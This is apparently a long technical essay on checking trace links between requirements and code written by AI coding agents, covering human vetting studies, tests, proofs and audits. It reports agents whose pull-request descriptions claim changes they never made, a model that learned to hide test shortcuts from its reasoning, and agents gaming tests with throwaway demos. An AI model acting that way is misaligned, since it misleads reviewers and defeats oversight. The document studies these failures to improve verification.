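*Automated Requirements Traceability* (Cuddeback, 2010) describes a study in which 33 students at two universities corrected sets of candidate links of varying quality. Whatever set they started with, their final sets tended toward the same region of precision and recall. Cuddeback and two colleagues also published results for 26 of these students separately. A larger analysis, *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011), added 51 students, of whom 38 worked on paper and 13 used a newer version of the tracing tool.

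All 84 participants worked on ChangeStyle, a small program that formats Java code. Its 32 requirements and 17 system tests form 544 possible pairs, of which 23 are true links. They had about an hour to remove false links and add missing ones. The table gives averages, and "low" means below 50%.

| Starting links | Participants | Precision | Recall | F2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 26% to 64% | 31% to 65% | 29% to 64% |
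| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 32% to 53% | 72% to 61% | 51% to 58% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | 76% to 61% | 29% to 53% | 40% to 51% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 75% to 73% | 72% to 64% | 72% to 65% |

Participants who received the best sets of links made them worse. On average, the sets lost about two true links and F2 fell by seven points. Individual results varied a lot, but the data are consistent with an average fall of 1 to 13 points. Nobody recovered the true set, although each true link appeared in at least one participant's answer.

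Dekhtyar and colleagues found that reviewers improved the links more when the starting set was less accurate, but those who started with the worst sets finished with almost the same F2 as those who started with the best. Their conclusion that lower starting accuracy leads to better performance by reviewers is therefore true only of the amount of improvement, and it is no reason to give reviewers bad links. It is more worrying that a better recovery tool may do little for the final links if people then vet them this way.

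The only personal factor that made a significant difference was how much effort participants said they had put into checking the proposed links. The 14 who reported the most effort finished with 45% recall, compared with 65% for the others who answered, because they rejected many true links. This result is tentative, since the researchers tested 11 factors against six measures and some would look significant by chance. Neither confidence nor experience with software or tracing made a significant difference.

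These participants were students whose extra credit didn't depend on accuracy, and they linked requirements to tests. Niu, Wang and Gupta (2016) studied links to code instead. In *Gray Links in the Use of Requirements Traceability*, they gave 90 undergraduates a list of candidate methods for one iTrust use case, which describes how a health worker documents an office visit. The list contained about 90% of the 20 methods that iTrust's developers had linked to the use case. Participants had 30 minutes and could reject candidates but not add any.

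| Task | Final precision | Final recall | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find all the methods that implement the use case | 57% | 56% | 0.14 |
| Change the use case and its code | 71% | 62% | 0.44 |
| Reuse the code in another program | 57% | 72% | 0.45 |

(Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they agree completely.)

The first group did what a reviewer normally does and rejected about seven of the roughly 18 true links on the list. The differences in accuracy between groups were not statistically significant, but people agreed much more when they knew what the links were for.

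Some of the remaining disagreement was legitimate. Of the methods judged by both of the other groups, about a fifth counted as links for one task but not for the other. Niu and colleagues call these gray links. Participants who correctly completed their task edited most of the gray links for that task and none of those for the other. A team should therefore tell its reviewers what a link is for and record that purpose with their decision.

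Using links can also expose vetting mistakes. During the reuse task, participants edited 11 methods that nobody in their group had accepted as links, but none of them went back to correct the list. Software could correct the list for them by comparing the methods a later change touches with the confirmed links.

### Whether warnings and explanations help

The limited evidence doesn't clearly show that asking reviewers to take more care would help. *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar) describes earlier observations that people tended to be wrong when they took unusually long over a link or reversed a decision. This doesn't prove that thinking longer causes mistakes, because a hard link would both take longer and be easier to get wrong.

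They also ran a pilot in which the tool warned people when it detected either behavior. The nine people who got warnings averaged 96% recall and 15.6% precision, compared with 77.6% and 8.3% for the five who didn't. The groups started out equal in size, but more people without warnings failed to finish. The pilot was too small to justify hurrying reviewers, but it does justify running a proper experiment.

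There is better evidence for explaining unfamiliar terms. *Generating and Visualizing Trace Link Explanations* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a requirement that a robot move to the next position in its task plan. In the linked design element, the "RCU" publishes an "AckermannDriveStamped message". The two share no meaningful words, so someone new to robotics could easily reject the link. The paper's tool searches research papers and the web for definitions, and can explain that the RCU is the robot's control unit and the message is a time-stamped driving command. In a user study, such explanations helped non-experts judge links more accurately. The tool's datasets link requirements to other requirements or to regulations, so the benefit for code is less certain.

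A definition helps the reader decide whether to accept or reject a link, but instead of definitions, language models usually write arguments for the links they have just proposed. In *Classifier or Prompt* (2025), for example, GPT-4o gives a rationale for each legal provision it links to a requirement, so that analysts can decide whether to accept the link. But a model can produce a plausible rationale for a false link. Alturayeif and colleagues found that one model linked two items because both mentioned the same ring buffer (a fixed-size area of memory that a program reuses), although neither directly affected the other.

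Published tests of such explanations don't show whether they improve vetting:

- Alor and colleagues collected explanations only for links that the model had identified correctly. Their results therefore don't cover explanations of false links, which are the ones most likely to mislead a reviewer.
- *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) had people rate explanations of links between goals or issues in the Rust programming language project and related chat discussions. A high rating means that the explanation is good, which isn't the same as helping someone reject a bad link.

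*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. If the same is true of trace links, explanations would lead reviewers to keep more true links and more false ones. That might be a good trade for estimating the effect of a change, given how many true links people reject, but it would be a bad one for finding unrequested code.

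### When a pull request's description does not match its code

An agent usually describes its changes in a pull request, and a reviewer may use that description to decide which requirement the changes serve. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 of these descriptions. They scored each one on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the agent had changed the kinds of file the description mentioned, and whether its wording suited the type of task. They counted a low combined score as a serious mismatch, which they found in 406 pull requests (1.7%).

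| Agent | Pull requests | Serious mismatch | Mismatched ones that were merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 8 of 234 |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 21 of 31 |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 1 of 2 |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 80 of 128 |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 5 of 11 |

Trace links normally point to merged code, so the mismatch rate among merged pull requests is more useful here than the rate among all pull requests. Copilot's overall rate was 8.7%, about 20 times Devin's 0.4%. But projects merged only eight of Copilot's mismatched pull requests, so its rate among merged ones was about 0.5%, roughly the same as Codex's. For all five agents together, the rate among merged pull requests was 0.6%.

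The researchers also classified 432 mismatched or partly matched cases by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description listed changes that the agent had not made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or placeholder text. These percentages are shares of the problem cases, not of all descriptions. Some of the unmade changes may be plans that an agent never carried out, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

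The two most common faults in agents' descriptions cause different problems for trace links. If a description lists a check for repeat feedback that the agent never wrote, a link based on that description makes the requirement look implemented. If the agent adds a ranking of tourists but doesn't mention it, the ranking could enter the project without anyone asking which requirement it serves.

The 1.7% estimate is probably too low. In a sample of 600 pull requests that people had labeled, the detector found only about 55% of the serious mismatches, and about 74% of the ones it flagged were real. Correcting for both errors would raise the estimate to about 2.4%. The corrected figure is rough because the researchers chose the sample to cover a range of scores, so it doesn't represent pull requests in general.

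The detector also can't identify a precise but false statement. If an agent writes "lock the account after five failed logins" and the code allows fifty, the length, file types and task type all still fit. The dataset ends in August 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's agents compare.

### Why similar text is a weaker test

A second study of the same dataset appears more reassuring. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. It used shared words and embeddings to measure how similar each description was to the changed code. Agents scored slightly higher on every measure. With one embedding model, CodeBERT, the averages were 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people.

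Both results can be true. If about 98% of descriptions have no serious mismatch, a few hundred bad ones will hardly affect the average. The study also covered only merged pull requests, and projects merged 28% of pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80% of the rest.

Similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether one describes the other correctly. A description that gave the wrong login limit would score almost as high as a correct one. A score of 0.936 is also hard to interpret without a comparison, and Ogenrwot and Businge didn't report how high a description scores against code from an unrelated pull request. If unrelated pairs scored 0.90, 0.936 would be weak evidence even that the description belonged to the right change.

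Gong and colleagues tried to detect mismatches with a different embedding model, which flagged 60% of all pull requests. In the labeled sample, only 8.3% of the pull requests it flagged had serious mismatches. A vendor's similarity score is therefore poor evidence that an agent's descriptions are true.

### How often an agent's statements are wrong

Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, checked individual statements against the code of Extractor, a tool that works out data formats from Apple's compiled programs. Claude wrote all of Extractor's 21,000 lines of Python and a test suite of similar size, over 210 commits and 678 user instructions.

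Leith divided Claude's replies into separate statements and focused on the 6,818 that a user would be most likely to notice, such as those in conclusions and summary tables. Claude and OpenAI's Codex used the code, the session transcripts and later commits to score about 3,900 of them.

| Type of statement | Accurate, scored by Claude | Accurate, scored by Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single fact, such as how many tests passed | 94.3% | 94.4% |
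| An explanation of how existing code works | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| A diagnosis of what caused a problem | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| A proposed fix | 79.4% | 79.8% |

The figure for fixes is low partly because the scoring counted a proposal as inaccurate if the user decided not to adopt it. Excluding those proposals, accuracy was 93.4% by Claude's scoring and 92.2% by Codex's.

A reply usually contains several statements, which makes it more likely to contain an error than a single statement. Between 21.6% and 23.0% of replies contained at least one error, or 29.5% if proposed fixes count. About 8% contained two or more.

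Some errors contradicted evidence that Claude already had. It wrote that certain functions ran "millions of times", although its own measurement 33 seconds earlier had shown fewer than 300,000 calls for each. It also told the user that a file was missing because it was in a separate file system, when every attempt to create the file had failed.

The error most relevant to trace links concerned how Extractor recovered certain data classes. Claude attributed the result to one decoding route, but its later debugging showed that another was responsible. A trace link based on the first explanation would have pointed to the wrong code. The reason attached to a link is usually an explanation of this kind, and about one in ten such explanations was wrong. At that rate, a project with 200 links could expect about 20 faulty explanations.

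Leith also looked for coding errors that Claude had fixed before committing. These do not appear in the version history, but the session transcripts contain the failed tests. Claude wrote code on 105 occasions for which there was a usable transcript, and the tests caught a real error in 15 of them (14.3%). Eight of these errors were in the tests, four were in the program, and three occurred because Claude had not updated existing tests after a correct change. So the program was wrong in about 4% of cases, not counting errors that the tests missed.

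Even with full records, it wasn't always clear why a piece of code existed. Leith traced 1,848 blocks of code to their original commits and had the two models classify what had led to each commit, such as a design decision or a review of working code. Based on the totals, the models disagreed about at least 247 blocks, or 13%. If an auditor asks a model to infer reasons from old sessions, some of the answers will probably depend on which model is used.

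The scoring seems fairly reliable, since a person checked 400 verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the type of statement. But the error rates are only a rough guide for other projects, because all of this evidence comes from one project with one user, and reverse engineering is harder to explain than most business software.

### Shortcuts that the agent does not mention

Reviewers can sometimes also read a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working out what to do. This may reveal a shortcut that the final description omits, such as returning the exact value a test expects instead of calculating it, although the reasoning can omit the shortcut too.

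*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

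The percentages show that training can make a model's reasoning look better than its behavior. But the accident happened in one training run, so they don't predict how often a commercial agent hides shortcuts. If an agent's reasoning mentions a shortcut, the reviewer should investigate, but reasoning that mentions none is weak evidence that there were none. The same caution applies to session logs, even complete ones.

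### What a reviewer should see beside a link

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed to decide. For a trace link, the most important evidence is the requirement and the code. *Vetting automatically generated trace links* (Maro, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 33 participants in which the content of the linked items was more useful for vetting links than information about their context.

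Suppose a reviewer has to judge a link from SWR-101, the sensor requirement, to a function that an agent wrote. The screen could show this:

| Evidence | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Exact lines | Lines 40 to 52 of the sensor file, which reject readings above the maximum |
| Requirement version | Version 2, which requires a check of the range and the unit. The agent worked from version 1, which required only the range. |
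| Reason against the link | None of these lines checks the minimum or reads the unit. |

A reviewer given only a file name would have to find the relevant code, and might accept the link because the file is generally about sensors. The requirement's version matters because the agent's description could be accurate for version 1 and still mislead someone checking version 2.

The reviewer is shown a reason against the link because the agent's description and the tool's explanation will normally both support it. A separate model could write this objection from the requirement and the code, without reading the agent's description. The objection should identify something the reviewer can check, such as a missing comparison, rather than just say that the connection seems weak.

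This could lead people to reject even more true links, and they already reject many. In the example, the function implements part of SWR-101, so rejecting the link would be a mistake too. The reviewer should be able to record that the code implements part of the requirement and name the missing part. A second person could also look at rejected links before the team deletes them. This would likely recover some true links, because different participants in the ChangeStyle experiment found different ones.

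The reviewer should make a first decision before reading the agent's explanation, to reduce the risk of just agreeing with it. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on links to agent-written code, but a team can do so with little effort by mixing 20 links it knows are true and 20 it knows are false into the normal queue, then counting how many of each its reviewers accept. If they reject six of the true links and accept only one of the false ones, the objections are probably making them too strict.

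## Testing whether linked code meets its requirement

A reviewer can correctly accept a trace link to faulty code, because the link only identifies the code as an attempt to meet the requirement. To find out whether the code meets it, the team has to run the code or prove properties of it. Either method can also expose code that no requirement calls for, which is easy to overlook in a file with a correct link.

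### Tests that come from the requirement

A requirement-based test takes its inputs and expected results from the requirement, without looking at the code. Suppose the requirement is again "Lock a user's account after five failed logins", and an agent wrote this function for it:

```
1  def record_failed_login(account):
2      if account.email.endswith("@supplier.example"):
3          return
4      account.failures += 1
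5      if account.failures >= 5:
6          account.locked = True
```

Someone who has read only the requirement could write two tests. Test A enters a wrong password four times and checks that the account stays open. Test B enters it five times and checks that the account locks. Both pass for an ordinary customer's account.

LDRA, which sells testing tools, explains that teams instrument a copy of the code to record which lines the tests execute. They add calls that log each step. Here the log would include every line except line 3, which lets anyone guess passwords without limit on an account with a supplier's e-mail address, an exception that isn't in the requirement.

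DO-178C calls this kind of check structural coverage analysis. FAA research on the previous edition, DO-178B, gives it two purposes: to measure how complete the requirement-based tests are, and to help show that the software has no unintended functions. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, unexecuted code can mean four things, and the project manager has to act on each:

- A requirement is missing. Perhaps the company promised suppliers that it would never lock them out, and nobody wrote that down.
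- A test is missing. Another requirement may cover suppliers, but nobody has tested it.
- The code is extraneous. No requirement calls for it and the software doesn't need it, so someone should remove it.
- The code is deactivated, meaning that the team keeps it for another configuration and it shouldn't run in this one.

A coverage report can't show which of these applies to line 3, but a session log might if it contains the prompt that led the agent to add the exemption.

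The analysis also depends on where the tests came from. If the agent read its own function and added a test checking that suppliers' accounts stay open, all six lines would run and the exemption would no longer appear in the report.

How much a team must cover depends on the software's level. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds that each condition within a decision must be shown to affect the outcome on its own. The difference matters if the agent hides the exemption inside the decision:

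```
if account.failures >= 5 and not account.email.endswith("@supplier.example"):
```

Tests A and B now execute every statement and produce both outcomes, so coverage is complete at Levels C and B. Only Level A requires another test, in which a supplier's account reaches five failures. Whoever writes that test will find no requirement that justifies it.

Coverage at any level can't show that the agent left out required code. If the requirement also included e-mailing the user, only a test that checks for the e-mail would reveal the omission.

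### Changing the linked code

Full coverage shows that the lines ran, but a test can run them and check nothing. Mutation testing is stricter. A tool makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and reruns the tests. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

| Change to the original function | Test A (four failures, open) | Test B (five failures, locked) |
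| --- | --- | --- |
| Line 5: 5 becomes 6 | Passes | Fails |
| Line 5: 5 becomes 4 | Fails | Passes |
| Delete line 4 | Passes | Fails |
| Delete lines 2 and 3 | Passes | Passes |

The tests kill three of these four mutants, a mutation score of 75%. The surviving mutant removes the supplier exemption, so mutation testing finds the unrequested branch too. The table also shows that the requirement needs both tests, because code that locked accounts after four failures would pass Test B.

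A team can check a link by disabling the linked code and running the requirement's test. If the test still passes, the link is false, the test is weak or the code is redundant. A failure is less conclusive, because disabling shared code such as the database connection would make nearly every test fail. There is better evidence that the code implements the requirement if the test fails after a change specific to that requirement, such as changing a value it specifies from 5 to 6.

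*Building to the Test* (2026) shows why it is worth testing whether agents' code meets the requirement it is linked to. The researchers asked agents to build a software library. When the agents could use the tests while working, they passed them by putting the tested behavior into a throwaway demo, and either left the library unused or didn't build it. A link to the unused library could look correct and the tests would pass, even though the tested behavior came from the demo. One of the paper's checks, a "no-op ablation", replaces the real code with code that does nothing.

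The main drawback of mutation testing is that someone has to examine the surviving mutants, because some of them change the text of the code without changing its behavior. For example, replacing ">= 5" with "== 5" makes no difference here unless someone can unlock an account without resetting the count, and the reviewer has to know whether that is possible.

Agents' tests do well by this measure. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests by three agents with human tests for the same projects:

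| Author | Mutation score | Line coverage | Average number of tests | Vacuous tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 74.6% | 89.4% | 219 | 14.5% |
| Cursor | 68.2% | 86.9% | 123 | 14.8% |
| Codex | 65.1% | 84.7% | 31 | 7.8% |
| Human | 53.7% | 74.2% | 49 | 10.1% |

A vacuous test here is apparently one that still passes when an empty stub replaces the real code. The agents and people didn't clearly differ in how often they wrote such tests. The number of tests is a poor guide to quality, since Codex scored higher than people on mutation testing with fewer tests.

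However, a mutation score measures whether tests detect changes to the current code, which may be wrong. If the function wrongly locked accounts after 50 failures and a test checked for that limit, the test would still kill the mutants that lock after 49 or 51.

### Finding out which code a test checks

If each test carries a requirement identifier, a team can link code to requirements by recording what each test executes. But a test also runs code it isn't meant to check. Test B creates an account, calls record_failed_login five times, and then calls is_locked to get the result, though it is meant to check only record_failed_login.

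*Mining unit test cases to synthesize API usage examples* (2022) reviews several rules for finding the subject, and each has a weakness:

- A naming rule removes "test" from the test's name and looks for code with the remaining name. It would find nothing for a test called test_lock_after_five_failures.
- Another rule picks the last code called before the test checks its result. In Test B that is is_locked, which only reports what another function did.
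- Dynamic slicing traces which executed code could have affected the result. It would probably include all three functions, and the review says that it overestimates what a test checks.

Combining execution with other evidence seems to work better than ignoring execution. *Using Evolutionary Coupling to Establish Relevance Links Between Tests and Code Units* (2022) compared TCTracer, which uses execution traces, with CEMENT, which links tests and methods only by whether developers tend to change them together. TCTracer generally did better, though CEMENT found some links that TCTracer missed. But people made the reference links by hand and may have favored tests and methods with similar names, which would make name-based evidence look more reliable than it is.

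Execution is therefore more useful for rejecting links than for confirming them. If none of a requirement's tests run a linked function, those tests are no evidence that the function works. One common reason is a mock, a stand-in that replaces a real component. Mocks are often sensible, but a test that replaces the linked code with a mock doesn't test that code. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that, within the same repositories, 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 28% of other test commits.

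### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

Suppose the agent takes "after five failed logins" to mean that the account locks on the sixth failure. It writes the code that way, along with a test that checks that the account is open after five failures and locked after six. The test passes, runs every line, and kills any mutant that changes the limit. All the evidence so far would support the link, but the code would still violate the requirement.

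*FeatureArc* (2026) measured how well agents' own tests predict success on hidden tests. The benchmark has agents build features in stages, and the hidden tests decide whether each stage succeeded. The researchers compared attempts at the same stage that ended with the agent's own tests passing with those that ended with them failing. The first group passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, only slightly more often than the second group, which passed 47.9% of the time.

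In 239 stages, the agent's tests covered every stated criterion and passed, but its code still failed the hidden tests. The cause was wrong logic or a misread specification in 54.4% of these stages, and a missed case or partial implementation in another 24.3%. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5, so the problem affects newer models too.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) found the same pattern in a system that repeatedly revises code and tests together. In most of its failures, the code passed the system's own tests but failed tests the system had not seen. The paper explains that the code and tests can come to agree with each other while both omit something the project needs. In less than 10% of failures, the agent instead changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test or dropped a valid test to suit wrong code.

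A team can have one agent write the repair and another write the test. *ExecCritic* (2026) gives the second agent the bug description and the unrepaired code, but not the repair. That agent must work out the expected behavior and write a test that fails on the unrepaired code. The test-first instructions in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) add that the test must fail for the right reason, since a missing import would also make it fail. Agents seldom run their tests on the starting code first unless prompted. In one set of 321 cases that *FeatureArc* examined, the agent did so in only 23.

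Independent tests also cause some false alarms. In *FeatureArc*, the hidden tests failed in 1,304 stages. In about 140 of these, the tests didn't compile because the agent had used different names or data types from those in the tests. Before dividing the work, the team should agree on the names and types that the code and tests will share.

A second agent may still misread the requirement in the same way, especially if it uses the same model. The easiest protection is for the person who approved the requirement to write down a few expected results, such as "open after four failures, locked after five". This takes a minute and removes the ambiguity for both agents.

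### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A formal proof is the strictest way to connect a requirement to code because it can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs someone chose. Someone first translates the requirement into a formal statement, a precise mathematical claim about the program. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code satisfies the statement, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

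Models are well suited to writing the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. A reviewer has to trust the formal statement, but doesn't have to trust the agent or read its proof.

The largest recent example is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which describes work with a partner company, Theorem. It started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them cause a failure. Claude proved properties of 239 of these test programs, covering 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover:

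| Part of the claim | What the proofs cover |
| --- | --- |
| Result | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB |
| Code | The parts of each library that the fuzz test calls, compiled for RISC-V processors |
| Environment | A model of Linux with one thread and a fixed amount of memory |

These proofs give a much stronger result than any amount of fuzzing could. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they total about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Claude patched some of the libraries first, so those proofs apply to the repaired code and not to the version people had already installed.

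But the proofs don't show that the libraries do what their users need. An image library could display every picture upside down without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the related point that logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Locking an account after fifty failed logins is a bug of this kind. The requirement "doesn't crash" was also unusually easy to translate, because it means much the same for every program and the fuzz tests already expressed it in code.

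Part of the same project checked code against something closer to a requirement. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to RFC 1950, the document that specifies its data format. Such a proof shows conformance only if the document was translated correctly into a formal specification.

Other projects extend proofs to more kinds of code and properties. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are far more common than RISC-V ones. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties, such as authentication, of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications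 and descriptions of the processor. Software checks the proof, but people have to judge the specifications and descriptions, and a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) says a reviewer of such work must still ask whether the formal specification is right, whether the team proved the right properties, and what the proofs assume. The paper's proofs don't rule out timing leaks, for example, so the team tests for those separately.

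### Translating a requirement into a formal statement

The login requirement shows how hard the translation can be. A first attempt might be that any account with at least five failures is locked. A program that locks every account from the start satisfies this. The obvious correction is to make the condition work in both directions:

$$\text{locked}(a) \iff \text{failures}(a) \geq 5$$

This rules out the program that locks everyone's account, but it also forbids an administrator from locking an account for fraud. Someone has to decide whether the requirement was meant to forbid this.

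A less visible problem is that "failures" could refer to the counter in the agent's code. The original function would then satisfy the statement despite the supplier exemption, because it never increases the counter for suppliers. Their accounts would always have zero failures and stay unlocked, and the proof would succeed. To expose the exemption, the statement must define "failures" as the number of wrong passwords entered. A model that writes the statement while looking at the code could easily choose the counter instead.

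Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make this sort of mistake in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They collected 1,403 short C programs written by people for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave three models the problem description and a program, without saying whether the program was right, and asked for a formal statement of the requirement. A verifier then tried to prove that the program satisfied that statement.

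| Model | Wrong programs that got a faithful statement | Wrong programs that passed | Correct programs that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 3.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.3% | 7.6% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.6% | 9.2% | 14.6% |

The third column matters most for assurance. With GPT-5.5, 159 programs passed, and 33 of them (21%) were wrong. With GPT-5.4-mini, more than half of those that passed were wrong. These shares are high partly because almost two thirds of all the programs were wrong. If only one program in ten were wrong, about 1.6% of those that passed with GPT-5.5 would be wrong.

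In 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 false passes, the statement followed the faulty code. In the other six, it was too weak to expose the fault. The second column may understate GPT-5.5's ability, because the automatic classification couldn't categorize 42% of its valid statements. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, so a team that leaves them on might get better results.

A higher rate of successful proofs can be a bad sign. GPT-5.5's statements passed for 36.6% of correct programs when the model read only the code, compared with 25.2% when it also read the requirement. In one example, where the task was to count the cells in a growing shape, the model copied the program's formula into the statement, so the proof showed only that the formula equaled itself.

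Specifications in published benchmarks have similar faults. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) cite a manual check of one verified-code benchmark that found about a tenth of the specifications too weak and another sixth poorly translated.

Amster and colleagues built a tool to catch such errors. One model translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares that English with the requirement. On contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the tool caught 94.5% of the faulty contracts and accepted 91.7% of the sound ones. The benchmark includes only faulty contracts that pass verification. Letting the first model see the requirement reduced the share of faults caught by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points across the languages tested. Back-translation helped most when the model judging the match was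 weak. The strongest judge did about as well when it compared the requirement directly with the formal statement.

The examples were short, and many of the faults were artificial, so a long specification would probably be harder to check. A team can also test the formal statement. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) runs specifications on sample cases, and Amster and colleagues report that a model judge missed a quarter of the specification failures this caught. For the login requirement, a useful case would be a supplier's account that is still open after five wrong passwords. If the formal statement allows this, the statement is wrong, even if a long proof depends on it.

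## Auditing a project from its links

An outside auditor rarely has time to recheck every trace link, so the audit usually depends on a sample. Sampling works well for estimating how many links are false but poorly for finding missing ones. Identifying false or missing links doesn't show who accepted the code or on what grounds, so the auditor also needs records of approvals, tests and versions.

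### What a random sample can show

Suppose an auditor picks 59 links at random, compares each requirement with its code, and finds every link correct. If 5% of the project's links were wrong, the chance of this result would be:

$$0.95^{59} = 0.0485$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the links are wrong. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a sample of 300 links, all correct, would lower it to 1%.

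A single wrong link among the 59 raises the limit to about 8%. An auditor who wants to tolerate a few errors and still claim "under 5%" needs a larger sample:

| Wrong links allowed | Sample needed | Chance that a project with 1% wrong links passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

The smallest sample takes the least work to check, but almost half of the projects with only 1% wrong links would fail the audit. The auditor should choose a row before starting, because adding links after a bad result until the project passes would make the 95% meaningless.

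The auditor also has to draw the sample from the complete list, because a team that chooses its own examples will choose good ones. The calculation still works if an agent got a whole batch of links wrong in one session, because the auditor draws the links at random. Picking ten requirements and counting all their links as separate evidence would be a problem.

The 5% limit also assumes that the auditor judges every link correctly, which people often failed to do in the vetting experiments. If the auditor recognized only four out of five false links, 59 apparently correct ones would support a limit of about 6%. More importantly, the limit counts every link equally. In a project with 1,000 links, 5% is 50 wrong links, and one of them could belong to the requirement that a pump stop at high pressure. Safety requirements need their own sample, or a full check if they have only a few dozen links.

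### Why missing links are harder

DEBATER, the tool in which agents argue for and against links, proposed 1,513 of iTrust's 29,606 possible pairs when Banerjee and colleagues used the inclusive prompt. The 28,093 pairs it left out contained 59 true links, or one in 476. Checking a random sample of 300 of those pairs would take an auditor ten hours at two minutes per pair. The sample would contain 0.6 missing links on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none.

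Finding no missing links would also prove very little, because up to about 1% of the unproposed pairs, or 280, could still be missing links. DEBATER found only 227 true links, so it could have missed more than half of all the true links. To have a 95% chance of finding even one missing link, the auditor would need to read about 1,400 pairs, which would take 47 hours.

It is better to pick requirements at random and search the whole codebase for the code that implements each one. Twenty random iTrust requirements would have about 44 true links in total, and DEBATER would have missed about nine. Missing links are no more common among the pairs searched this way than among 300 unrelated pairs, but an engineer tracing one requirement can follow calls from file to file and skip whole folders, which isn't possible with unrelated pairs.

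To look for unrequested code, the auditor can start from the code, picking functions at random and asking which requirement justifies each. The auditor has to check individual lines too. The login function with the supplier exemption, for example, has a valid requirement, but two of its six lines are unjustified.

An auditor may also want to know whether a particular requirement has all its links. DEBATER's average recall with the inclusive prompt was 71%. If a requirement has six links and the tool misses links independently, the chance that it finds all six is:

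$$0.71^6 = 0.13$$

Misses are probably not independent, because the same cause can hide several links at once. The 74 links that TRACER missed for Dronology's waypoint requirement were mostly to files that apply the rule without stating it. Misses can also cluster around one file. In iTrust, DEBATER failed to link GetUserNameAction, which looks up names, to the lab procedure use case. The file's documentation never mentions lab procedures, and presumably doesn't mention most of the other features that display names.

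When misses cluster, more than 13% of requirements have all their links, and others are missing a large share of theirs. In the extreme case, the tool would find every link for 71% of requirements and none for the rest. Recall also depends heavily on the project. The calculation behind the 13% gives 34% for eTour and 2% for Dronology, so an auditor shouldn't apply the average to a new codebase. If misses cluster, an auditor who finds one missing link has good reason to search for others belonging to the same requirement or file.

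### Who approved which version, and when

Accountability requires someone to be able to explain a decision and answer for it. For a change to the code, that means knowing who approved the requirement, who approved the change, what evidence they had, which exact version it concerned, and in what order these things happened. A correct trace link settles none of this. In a constructed example, an agent is working on the requirement to lock accounts after five failed logins:

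| Time | Event | Version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2 | The product owner approves the requirement | Requirement, version 3 |
| March 9, 10:00 | The agent submits the locking function | Commit A |
| 10:20 | The tests pass | Commit A |
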